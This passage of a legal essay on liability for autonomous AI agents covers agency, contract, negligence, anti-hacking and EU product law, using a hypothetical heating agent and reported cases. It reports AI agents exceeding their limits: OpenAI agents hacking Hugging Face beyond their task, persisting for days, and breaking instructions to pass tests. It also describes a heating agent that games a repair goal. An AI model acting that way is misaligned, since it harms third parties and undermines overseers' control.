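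*CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* reached the opposite result. A man bought scrap railway cars using an email address with another company's domain name, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued the company whose domain he had used. The court held that an email address alone didn't entitle the seller to believe that he could buy railway cars on that company's behalf.

The plumber's position is closer to the singers', provided the property company had publicly put the agent in charge of ordering repairs. The €200 limit was internal, and three modest orders would not necessarily look odd. If the plumber knew of the limit and suggested splitting the job, the claim based on apparent authority would fail.

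A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, a principal can do this by knowingly accepting the act's benefits. If the property manager discovered the split orders halfway through the repair and let the plumber finish, she would probably have ratified them. But an AI agent may place thousands of orders that nobody reads, and it is harder to show that a company knowingly accepted an order that appears only in a log.

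None of these doctrines strictly applies to an AI agent under the Restatement, because they concern dealings between persons. Frankfurt Kurnit still expects US courts to use them and to treat a user's commands, settings and permissions as evidence of what the user authorised. The element of what the agent "reasonably believes" is awkward to apply to software. A court could avoid deciding whether software has beliefs by asking instead what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instructions.

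A limit on an agent's authority has a different effect when the agent is an AI. Riedl and Desai explain that a human agent who exceeds a limit may be liable to the third party as well as to the principal. The law presumes that agents promise third parties that they have the authority they claim. If the plumber could not recover from the property company, he could therefore sue a human caretaker for his loss. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026) points out that an AI agent is not a separate legal actor that can absorb or share such liability. With an AI caretaker, either the company pays the plumber or he bears the loss.

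Written limits on AI agents also lack the threat of punishment that backs limits on human agents. Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents, may not work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Desai and Riedl agree that penalties suited to humans are the wrong approach, but they are more confident about the alternatives. They use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, partly through application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to send each other requests. An API can block a payment above a set amount, whatever the agent's goal. They suggest that such controls may constrain AI agents more strongly than the law constrains human agents.

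They are probably right about simple spending limits. An API that rejected any order above €200 would be harder to disobey than a memo, though it would also have accepted the split orders. Banks can reverse some mistaken card payments, as Riedl and Desai note, but other harms, such as a flood, are irreversible.

An agent can follow its user's instructions exactly and still access a system without authorization, because the user's permission does not necessarily bind the system's owner. In March 2026, a US federal court issued a preliminary injunction against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity that logged into users' Amazon accounts at their request. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the court found that Amazon was likely to succeed because the agent had the users' permission but not Amazon's. The dispute then went to a federal appeals court.

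### Contracts that software makes

Contract law has dealt with automated transactions for decades and mostly treats the program as a tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, calls a program that acts without review by an individual an "electronic agent". The term is misleading, because the official commentary describes such a program as a machine and its user's tool. Under UETA, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognises contracts made through electronic agents, as Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) explains. The Act requires the program's action to be legally attributable to the person the contract would bind, but it does not set out how to decide whether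 it is.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) included a rule for attributing the actions of automated systems in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only where a state enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

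Suppose the property company's agent orders 40 boilers for a building that has one. The supplier knows the building and should realise that something has gone wrong, so it could not hold the company to the order. The three €190 orders would stand, because the plumber had no reason to suspect anything. Apparent authority would lead to the same results, but the model law does not require treating the software as a representative. It also protects the user only against people who had reason to be suspicious, so an innocent supplier does not bear the loss from the agent's mistake.

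It is harder to determine what the other side knew when the other side is also a program. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut its platform off from outside market prices. The platform began automatically closing some customers' positions by buying ether, a cryptocurrency, at whatever price was available. B2C2's program lacked the data to calculate a price, so it offered ether at its preset fallback of 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate. The trades went through, and Quoine cancelled them the next day.

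B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine replied that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 must have known. No human at B2C2 had known of the trades when they happened, so the court asked what the programmer knew or believed between writing the program and the trades. He had chosen the fallback price as a precaution and had not foreseen that somebody would trade at it by mistake. A majority held that B2C2 could enforce its contracts. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Mance thought such a trader would have seen at once that there had been a serious error.

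The majority's test suits a program that does only what its programmer specified. The trial judge had described B2C2's software in those terms and left open how the law should treat a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own. An AI agent may take an action that no person chose. The developer's engineers know nothing of the building, and the property manager did not write the program. If the boiler supplier also used an agent, that agent's trace might contain the conclusion that the order for 40 boilers was a mistake. Under the majority's approach, the supplier could say that no human had known. Mance's question, or UNCITRAL's "should have known", would make that excuse much weaker.

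### A supplier that decides for its customers

Under all these rules, responsibility falls mainly on the user. *Mobley v. Workday*, a pending US case, concerns whether the company that supplies the software can also be responsible for the decisions its customers make with it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

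In Mobley v. Workday, the plaintiff relied on wording in federal discrimination law that extends an employer's duties to "any agent" of the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. She reasoned that Workday's software allegedly took part in hiring decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than just applying employers' criteria mechanically. By contrast, if an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everybody over 40, the spreadsheet's supplier would not be an agent.

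Frankfurt Kurnit says the court reasoned that the AI tools could function as the employer's agent. But the alleged agent is Workday, a company that can consent, pay and appear in court, so the case fits the Restatement's rule that only persons can be agents. California's employment regulations of October 2025 likewise define "agent" to cover any person who performs a function traditionally exercised by the employer, even through an automated system.

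A legal agent must be subject to the principal's control, which is the difficult element to establish because an employer can't inspect Workday's decision rules. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) argues that the employer needs only a right of control, even if it rarely uses it. Employers can override individual results, audit them, turn features off or end the contract. That standard seems too broad on its own, since nearly every customer can end a contract with a supplier. Chang's test of "decisional weight" better distinguishes agents from other suppliers. A supplier that only provides a database of candidates has no decisional weight. If a supplier's recommendations are formally optional but recruiters almost never reject them, it has as much as if it rejected applicants itself.

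On Chang's account, a company that publishes a model for anyone to download is not the agent of an employer that runs it, because neither acts for the other. The integrator in the heating case could be closer to Workday if it operated the agent for the landlord and had taken over the repair desk's work. But Mobley's claim depends on a statute that makes an employer's agents directly liable, and the neighbour has no such statute to rely on. The neighbour would normally have to show that the integrator was itself at fault or is liable for the product it supplied.

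Workday told ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*) that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control of the process. This defence weakens the claim that employers delegated the decision to Workday, but it strengthens the claim that Workday worked under their control.

The dispute has moved to whether applicants can sue as a group. Lin provisionally allowed a collective claim for age discrimination in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify a wider class alleging discrimination on several grounds. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday used the same screening system for all its customers, so a court can judge its effects on all applicants together. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to stop the age claim from proceeding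 collectively. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports Workday's argument that each customer configures the software differently and that nobody has shown that the tools assessed most of the applications. Lin has scheduled a hearing on the class for March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday was the employers' agent or whether its software discriminated.

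### What attribution leaves open

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn create a "responsibility gap", because nobody controls their behaviour enough to be fairly responsible for it. A company could try to use this as a defence by arguing that the AI acted by itself. California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

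The statute leaves the defendant its other defences, along with evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so it does not by itself establish liability. If the heating case happened in California, the property company could not argue that the agent, rather than the company, had turned off the heating. It could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the burst pipe, or that the integrator should have built in a minimum temperature.

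Courts will find it hard to separate the claim that an agent acted by itself from the claim that its developer could not have foreseen the act, because the same evidence often supports both. A developer may show a court thousands of tests in which the agent never touched the heating. A judge would have to admit the tests as evidence of what the developer could foresee, but stop the developer from using them to suggest that the agent alone was to blame.

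Attributing the agent's acts to the property company closes most of the supposed gap for contracts, but much less of it for accidents. Under the contract, the company has to pay the plumber €570 unless he had reason to doubt the orders, and it receives a repair in return. In the accident, attribution establishes that the company turned off the heating, but not that it was careless, since a company that chose its software carefully might have done the same. If a human caretaker had been careless, that would have been enough to make the company pay. Because an agent did it, the neighbour has to show that people were careless earlier, such as in choosing the goal, granting access to the boiler or failing to test the product in winter, unless the law imposes liability without fault.

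## Foreseeability, negligence and intent when nobody planned the act

To recover the €2,400 in negligence, the neighbour must prove four elements. The defendant must have owed the neighbour a duty of care and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person in the same position. The breach must have caused damage of a kind that such a person would have foreseen. All four elements are harder to prove when nobody ordered or specifically expected the action.

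The neighbour can probably show that the property company owed them a duty, since it controls the heating next door. It would be harder to show that the developer did, because it has never heard of the building and, if it owed the neighbour a duty, might owe one to almost everybody. Courts also consider the type of loss. They readily recognise a duty not to damage people's belongings, but are much more reluctant to recognise one when the loss is purely financial, as it would be if an agent cancelled a stranger's booking.

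A court normally decides whether there was a breach by comparing what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done. Nobody at the company was doing anything when the heating went off, so the court would have to judge earlier, more ordinary decisions. Landlords have little established practice with agents to compare those decisions with.

Causation requires proof that proper care would have prevented the flood. Suppose the integrator carelessly failed to test the agent in winter conditions. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so the agent might have left the heating on in every test, and the integrator would then have sold the same product. A missing approval step is a better basis for the claim, as long as the property manager would have read the request before approving it.

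In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that explains how English law applies to new technology, published its legal statement on liability for AI harms. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*, the taskforce concluded that the common law can generally handle these disputes without wholesale reform. It expects companies in a supply chain to divide most of the risk by contract, and negligence to matter most where no contract does so. The neighbour, who has no contract with any of the three companies, is in that position. The statement does not bind the courts. Existing law probably gives a judge the means to decide the neighbour's claim, but it is still unclear whether the claim would succeed.

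### Foreseeing the kind of harm

A defendant can be liable without having foreseen the exact event. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned an eight-year-old boy. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found the defendant liable because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not foreseeable.

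A year later, a burned factory worker lost his case in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*. Somebody had knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid, and the employer could have foreseen that a splash might burn people nearby. There was no harmful splash, but the heat changed the cover chemically, and the liquid erupted a minute or two later. The Court of Appeal treated an eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, because both victims suffered a foreseeable injury in an unforeseeable way.

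A court that hears the neighbour's claim will therefore have to choose how specifically to describe the harm. Hardly anyone would have predicted that an agent would silence a noisy radiator by turning off the heating in an empty flat during a frost, although almost anyone would agree that software can cause some harm. A more useful description, between these two, is that an agent with access to the heating might leave a building too cold and damage it.

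A good reason to prefer the middle description is that precautions work against kinds of harm. A minimum temperature would have protected the pipe whatever the agent's reason for turning off the heating. If the law required people to foresee the exact sequence, defendants could escape almost any claim by describing the accident in more detail. The broadest description would make every accident with software foreseeable, so the test would no longer exclude anything.

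The attack on Hugging Face shows the same difference. OpenAI could hardly have predicted that hundreds of its agents would attack another company partly to find out how a scorer worked. But agents practising hacking could plausibly reach systems outside the exercise, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. That precaution is evidence that the company foresaw this kind of harm, but also that it took care. A court would still have to decide whether the precaution was good enough.

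### What each company could have known

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst argued in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that many AI errors are unforeseeable to users. He was concerned mainly with people who act on an AI system's advice, such as doctors. They use the system because it finds patterns that humans miss, which also makes its mistakes hard for them to recognise. A doctor may know that a diagnostic system sometimes errs without knowing which recommendations to distrust. A patient harmed by bad advice from the system has no negligence claim against the doctor who followed it if a reasonable doctor would have done the same.

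Selbst's argument is weaker for agents than it first appears. A deployer can limit what an agent's decisions can do, which can protect people even if nobody sees or recognises a bad decision before it takes effect. Even without knowing when the agent would misjudge a repair request, the property manager could have seen that it didn't need full control of the boiler.

The company that knows about a risk may not be the one that can prevent it. *Locating Fault for AI Harms*, by Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, discusses this problem and treats such harms as products of a whole system of companies, people and software. The developer may know that its models take shortcuts when scored on speed, but the landlord writes the goal and has probably never heard of reward hacking. Each can truthfully say that it lacked either the knowledge or the control needed to prevent the flood.

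This excuse gets weaker as information spreads. The legal test is what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have known, which can include things the defendant never tried to find out. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues argue in *Position: AI Agents & Liability* that technical research already points to categories of foreseeable harm and to reasonable steps developers can take against them. By July 2026, for example, anyone who followed the field could have read that agents break explicit instructions in order to pass tests.

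Companies have also disclosed a growing number of real incidents. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) lists an intrusion into an Australian government website and more than 16,500 scans of the United Nations' website, and reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties. A developer whose agent broke into a stranger's server in 2027 would find it hard to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable.

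In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, somebody flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of malicious packages. According to Dickinson Wright, independent researchers later linked that attack to a swarm of OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. The RubyGems attack is strong evidence that OpenAI could foresee the one on Hugging Face if OpenAI knew of the link by July, or should have known, but much weaker evidence if nobody could reasonably have made the connection until afterwards.

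Published incidents also don't reach everyone equally. A court could reasonably expect a developer to know the research on its own models, and an integrator to follow reports about agents like the one it sells. It would expect less of a small landlord, though any landlord knows that pipes can freeze. The neighbour's best argument against the property company may therefore be that it let something other than a competent person control the heating in an empty flat in winter, an argument that has little to do with AI.

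### What reasonable care costs

Foreseeability alone does not make a defendant negligent. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball struck a woman in the road outside a ground. Batsmen had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in thirty years. The House of Lords accepted that the accident was foreseeable but held that the risk was too small to require the club to do more.

The American judge Learned Hand stated the trade-off as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the loss if it did (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). A precaution is due if

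*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose the property company could require the agent to ask a human before turning off any heating, and each request would cost €3 of the manager's time. A burst pipe costs €2,400. If one shut-off in 500 leads to frost damage, the expected loss per shut-off is 0.002 × €2,400 = €4.80. That exceeds the €3 cost of asking, so reasonable care requires the confirmation step. If the reasonable estimate beforehand was one in 5,000, the expected loss is €0.48 and the company can leave the step out.

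| Reasonable estimate of frost damage | Expected loss per shut-off | Is a €3 confirmation due? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | €4.80 | Yes |
| 1 in 800 | €3.00 | Break-even |
| 1 in 5,000 | €0.48 | No |

The relevant estimate is the one a reasonable company would have made before the accident. If the true rate was one in 500 but all the available evidence suggested one in 5,000, the company was not careless to skip the step. It may still have been careless not to look for more evidence.

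The division of knowledge between companies matters here. One landlord with a few dozen shut-offs a year could easily have seen no frost damage. An integrator that collects records from hundreds of landlords might have seen enough burst pipes to estimate the rate at one in 500. Under the same formula, the integrator would then have to build in the step, or at least warn its customers, even though the landlord did not have to think of it.

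The result also depends on which precaution the claimant proposes. If the overall rate really is one in 5,000, one shut-off in ten happens during a frost, and those cause all the damage, then the rate during a frost is one in 500. Requiring the agent to ask before every shut-off would cost more than it saved, but requiring it to ask only during a frost would be worth its €3. A good lawyer for the neighbour would argue for the narrower rule. The property company's lawyer would answer that this rule seems obvious only because everyone now knows about the pipe.

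Courts weigh these factors without calculating them, because they seldom have reliable probabilities and some losses, such as an injury, have no market price. The probability is especially uncertain for an agent, because a new version of the model may behave differently from the one that produced the records.

The formula can also leave the victim of a careful company uncompensated. If one shut-off in 5,000 causes an accident, the property company saves €15,000 in confirmation costs for every €2,400 of damage. It has therefore behaved reasonably, and the neighbour bears the loss without sharing in the savings. Strict liability would make the company pay for the damage out of the money it saved on confirmations.

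### Intent and anti-hacking law

A negligence claim can at least be based on the carelessness of a person behind the agent. Many other laws require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, which makes them hard to apply to an action nobody anticipated. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. It carries criminal penalties and also allows a victim to sue if the loss is at least $5,000. One of its offences covers reckless damage, but only if the defendant accessed the computer intentionally.

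A company's intent normally comes from the people who work for it. OpenAI's instructions to its agents ruled out the attack on Hugging Face, so on the known facts nobody at the company intended the break-in. The agents wrote in some of their reasoning that the attack exceeded the task, but an agent isn't a person whose intent the statute covers. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm warned that hacking laws could be limited in some cases by the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

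Intent may not require proof that somebody wanted the intrusion, because the law often treats a result as intended if the defendant knew it was practically certain to follow. A manager who let agents keep running after seeing them break into one outside system after another would be in a much worse position than one who knew only that they might. Knowing of a serious risk that falls well short of certainty is usually recklessness, which does not satisfy the CFAA's requirement of intentional access.

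Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, want courts to close gaps like this by treating an agent's conduct as intentional where a particular legal doctrine calls for it. They argue, according to the law firm Jones Walker's summary on Mondaq, that courts have always inferred intent from what people do, without having to look inside anyone's mind, and that they impute it to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would not make the agent itself liable. They write that "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target", and that responsibility could pass to developers, integrators, deployers or users.

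They propose that courts consider five factors. The first two columns below give their test, and the others apply it to the heating case and the attack on Hugging Face.

| Factor | What a court would consider | Heating case | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The gap between what a human directed and what the system did | Large | Large |
| Goal persistence | Whether the system pushed towards an objective across obstacles | Slight: one command closed the request | Strong: the agents kept trying for days |
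| Inducement of reliance | Whether its design earned trust or emotional engagement | Slight | Slight |
| Opacity | Whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour | The log shows the command but perhaps not the reason | Investigators had messages and written reasoning |
| Deployment context | Whether the setting was high-risk or the users vulnerable | Homes in winter | A hacking test with reduced safeguards |

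Jones Walker cautions that these factors are not yet elements of a recognised legal test, and some of them seem to have little to do with intent. Persistence is fair evidence of purpose, since an agent that tries a second route after the first fails is pursuing something. But if a court cannot reconstruct what an agent did, that opacity is no evidence that the conduct was intentional, though it may be a reason to make the company disprove its fault. In the Hugging Face attack, the clearest sign of purpose was the agents' own messages, which made the agents less opaque.

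The autonomy factor creates a more serious problem. The further an agent departs from its instructions, the more readily a court would call its conduct intentional, yet a wide departure also suggests that nobody at the company wanted the result. This may be acceptable if the company only has to compensate the victim. It is much harder to justify in a criminal case, because the public normally takes a conviction for an intentional crime to mean that somebody chose to do wrong.

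### Who "accesses" a website

Anti-hacking law also requires a court to decide who accessed the computer. The March 2026 injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent depended on that decision. Precedent supported requiring Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have voluntarily shared their passwords (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

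On 4 August 2026 the same court vacated the injunction in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, becoming the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges concluded that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its website, because the user accesses the site with Perplexity's tool as an aid. Knight First Amendment Institute's statement *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports the same conclusion for California's equivalent law. The institute had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading.

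The court relied on how the product works. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) reproduces the court's explanation that the agent takes screenshots of the browser view and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The court said the agent "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs both those instructions and direction from the user. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but it refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. That left the August ruling in place and sent the case back to the trial court.

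The ruling is narrower than its publicity suggests. The judges decided, before any trial, only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these statutes. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the holding rests on the facts presented, so a case about an agent that ran entirely on its supplier's servers might end differently. The decision is also about access, and does not settle whether a company that supplies an agent has been negligent.

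More importantly, Perplexity's users wanted the agent to visit Amazon, whereas nobody had sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. A claimant could use the Amazon ruling against OpenAI by arguing that whoever uses an agent is the one accessing the site, and that OpenAI was using its own agents. OpenAI could reply that Perplexity's users counted as accessing Amazon because they had directed the visit, and that no human had directed the visit to Hugging Face.

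### The suits against OpenAI

A court may have to choose between those readings. On 29 September 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack. Its complaint relies on California's computer crime statute, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to do so. LASST also accuses OpenAI of using data from Hugging Face's systems without permission and introducing a "computer contaminant" into them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

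The words about causing access help LASST because it doesn't have to prove that OpenAI entered the system itself, but it still has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". LASST cites AB 316, which bars defendants in California from blaming the AI's autonomy, but losing that defence doesn't prove that OpenAI knew anything. The allegation that could help prove knowledge appears in the headline of Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If LASST can show that OpenAI had seen its agents break into outside systems before and carried on, its case is much stronger on both knowledge and foreseeability.

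LASST also alleges that OpenAI disabled the classifiers that restrict dangerous cyber activity and then failed to supervise the agents carefully, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. These allegations would suit a negligence claim well. A test of hacking skill may need some filters off, but the less an agent's own safeguards restrain it, the more a reasonable company would do to isolate and monitor it.

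LASST's standing to sue may be the weakest part of the suit. LASST says that, as far as it knows, no AI has hacked it. It says it can sue under the state's unfair competition law because it spent staff time and money responding to the incident. It wants an injunction to stop OpenAI's technology from accessing other people's systems without authorization. AB 316 applies to AI "alleged to have caused a harm to the plaintiff", so OpenAI could argue that the statute protects Hugging Face and not LASST. The nonprofit's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

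Florida's case against OpenAI is broader. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, after prosecutors reviewed conversations between the chatbot ChatGPT and the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. The claims include negligence, gross negligence, defective design and failure to warn, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court.

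On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. His motion cites the Hugging Face attack, other incidents and OpenAI's own warnings. Days earlier, Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes the motion's claim that the defendants admit to providing a service "without fully knowing how it works".

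Statements like these are useful evidence that OpenAI foresaw a loss of control in general. They are less useful for proving negligence, which also requires a particular failure of care and resulting damage. A warning about civilisation does not identify which precaution the company should have taken in July. Relying too heavily on such statements in court could also discourage companies from publishing warnings, leaving other companies with less information from which to foresee the same harm.

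Even if Florida wins completely, Tom's Hardware doubts that an order would bind OpenAI outside the state. It notes that the consumer protection law behind the motion provides for statewide injunctions. As of 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI was still fighting the LASST suit and Florida was still seeking its injunction.

### A bill with separate tests for operators and developers

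Two US senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, want to rewrite the intent requirement for agents. Their AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on 1 October 2026, would extend the CFAA to the companies that run agents and those that build them, with a different test for each.

According to MeriTalk, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss through hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent was capable of hacking and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

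The operator test, in that wording, seems to make the agent the reckless party. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a risk, so a court would have to decide whether software can be aware of a risk, or judge its conduct by some outward standard. Hawley's own account avoids this difficulty because, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that users should be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way". A court would then examine what the user knew about the agent before starting it, which courts have long experience of doing.

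The bill's test for developers uses the language of negligence, "had reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards", and has little to do with intent, but it would carry criminal penalties, including prison. Prosecutors could easily meet the knowledge requirement against a large developer, since such companies measure their models' hacking skills before release and often publish the results. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI was running a hacking test, so it could not deny knowing that its agents could hack. The dispute in such a case would be over whether the company's isolation and monitoring were reasonable, and a jury would weigh much the same things as in a negligence claim.

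That is a severe penalty for carelessness, but many legal systems already punish gross negligence that kills. Supporters can argue that a developer is usually the only party able to make a model less likely to break into systems, and that damages alone may not deter a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Integrators are harder to classify, because a firm that connects someone else's model to a set of tools has arguably developed an agent, and may also be an operator if it hosts the agent for its customers.

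Congress had not passed the bill when Dickinson Wright reviewed it on 9 November. Even if it becomes law, it will not help the neighbour in the heating case, whose loss involved no hacking, because the agent had full permission to use the boiler.

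## Liability without fault and the division of losses among companies

Under strict liability, the neighbour would not have to prove that anyone was careless. One argument for this rule is that it gives companies a reason to stop practices that cost others more than they save. The earlier estimate of expected frost damage was €0.48 per shut-off, too low for negligence law to require a €3 confirmation. Suppose that letting the agent turn off the heating, instead of sending a caretaker, saves the company only €0.30 each time. The neighbours lose more than the company saves, but the company has no reason to stop under negligence law, because courts usually examine how carefully somebody did something and seldom whether they did it too often. Under strict liability the company would have to pay for the damage, so it would send the caretaker. The economist Steven Shavell explained this difference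 between the two rules in 1980.

Strict liability can also spread losses. Losing €2,400 may be serious for one household, but an integrator with hundreds of customers can add the expected cost of accidents to its price, so everyone who benefits from the agent pays a little.

Outsiders also struggle to prove that a company was careless when they have never seen its software. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) summarises discussions among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, including employees of Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some thought a claimant might find it almost impossible to pinpoint what went wrong in an agent, partly because nobody can say definitively how much data it takes to train a model properly. Others replied that courts already deal with difficult technical evidence. This disagreement matters less under strict liability, because the claimant does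 not have to trace the error to a careless person.

In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine, and the House of Lords held the reservoir's owner liable without proof of carelessness. The rule covers the escape of dangerous things that somebody brings onto land for an unusual purpose. It would not help a neighbour flooded by household plumbing, which courts regard as an ordinary use. Some members of the Singapore group compared an agent's unexpected behaviour to such an escape, while others hesitated to call agents dangerous.

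### When an agent that works as built is defective

Agents are more likely to fall under product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if the manufacturer was careful. US law distinguishes defects in manufacture, design and warnings. A kettle with one loose wire has a manufacturing defect. If every kettle of that model has a handle that burns people, the design is defective.

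The heating agent had no manufacturing defect. The model produced a command, the scaffolding executed it and the boiler turned off. The neighbour would therefore have to argue that the design was defective because it set no minimum temperature and let the agent turn off the heating during a frost without approval. In many US states, a claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This test is close to the negligence calculation, so strict liability for designs is less strict than its name implies. The neighbour could point to frost protection as a cheap alternative, since ordinary thermostats have had it for decades.

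The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), uses a broader test. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider what safety the public at large can expect, taking into account any foreseeable use and the product's ability to learn after its sale. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so the integrator could not avoid liability just by stating in the manual that the agent may behave unexpectedly.

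The directive's introductory recitals add that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. Recitals only guide interpretation, and the binding article still requires a lack of expected safety, so not every harmful surprise is a defect. Suppose the agent had turned off the heating because a tenant smelled gas, and a pipe had then frozen. A sensible caretaker would have done the same, so the damage would not show that the agent was defective. But people can reasonably expect heating software not to freeze a building just to silence a noise.

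This test suits agents fairly well because the court can ask what protection people were entitled to expect, however the agent reached its decision, and does not have to find a broken part. The integrator could still contest the claim. If it later added a minimum temperature, for example, that improvement alone would not prove that the earlier version was defective.

### Who pays under the EU directive, and for what

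The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. In the heating case, the integrator is the agent's manufacturer. The developer can also be liable, as a component manufacturer, if a defect in its model made the agent defective. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or authorised representative. If no liable company in the EU can be identified, a distributor may have to pay unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

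The property company is normally outside the directive because it only uses the agent. It would count as a manufacturer if it had built the agent for its own use, or had substantially modified it and put it into service. Choosing a goal, even a bad one, from the settings the integrator offers would hardly be a substantial modification.

The integrator would probably blame that goal. But the directive does not allow a court to reduce a manufacturer's liability on the ground that someone other than the victim contributed to the damage. The integrator would have to show that the agent was safe for any foreseeable use, and it is easy to foresee that a landlord will want repair requests closed quickly. The developer has a better defence, since a component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product. It could argue that the integrator had connected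 a general-purpose model to a boiler with no minimum temperature set.

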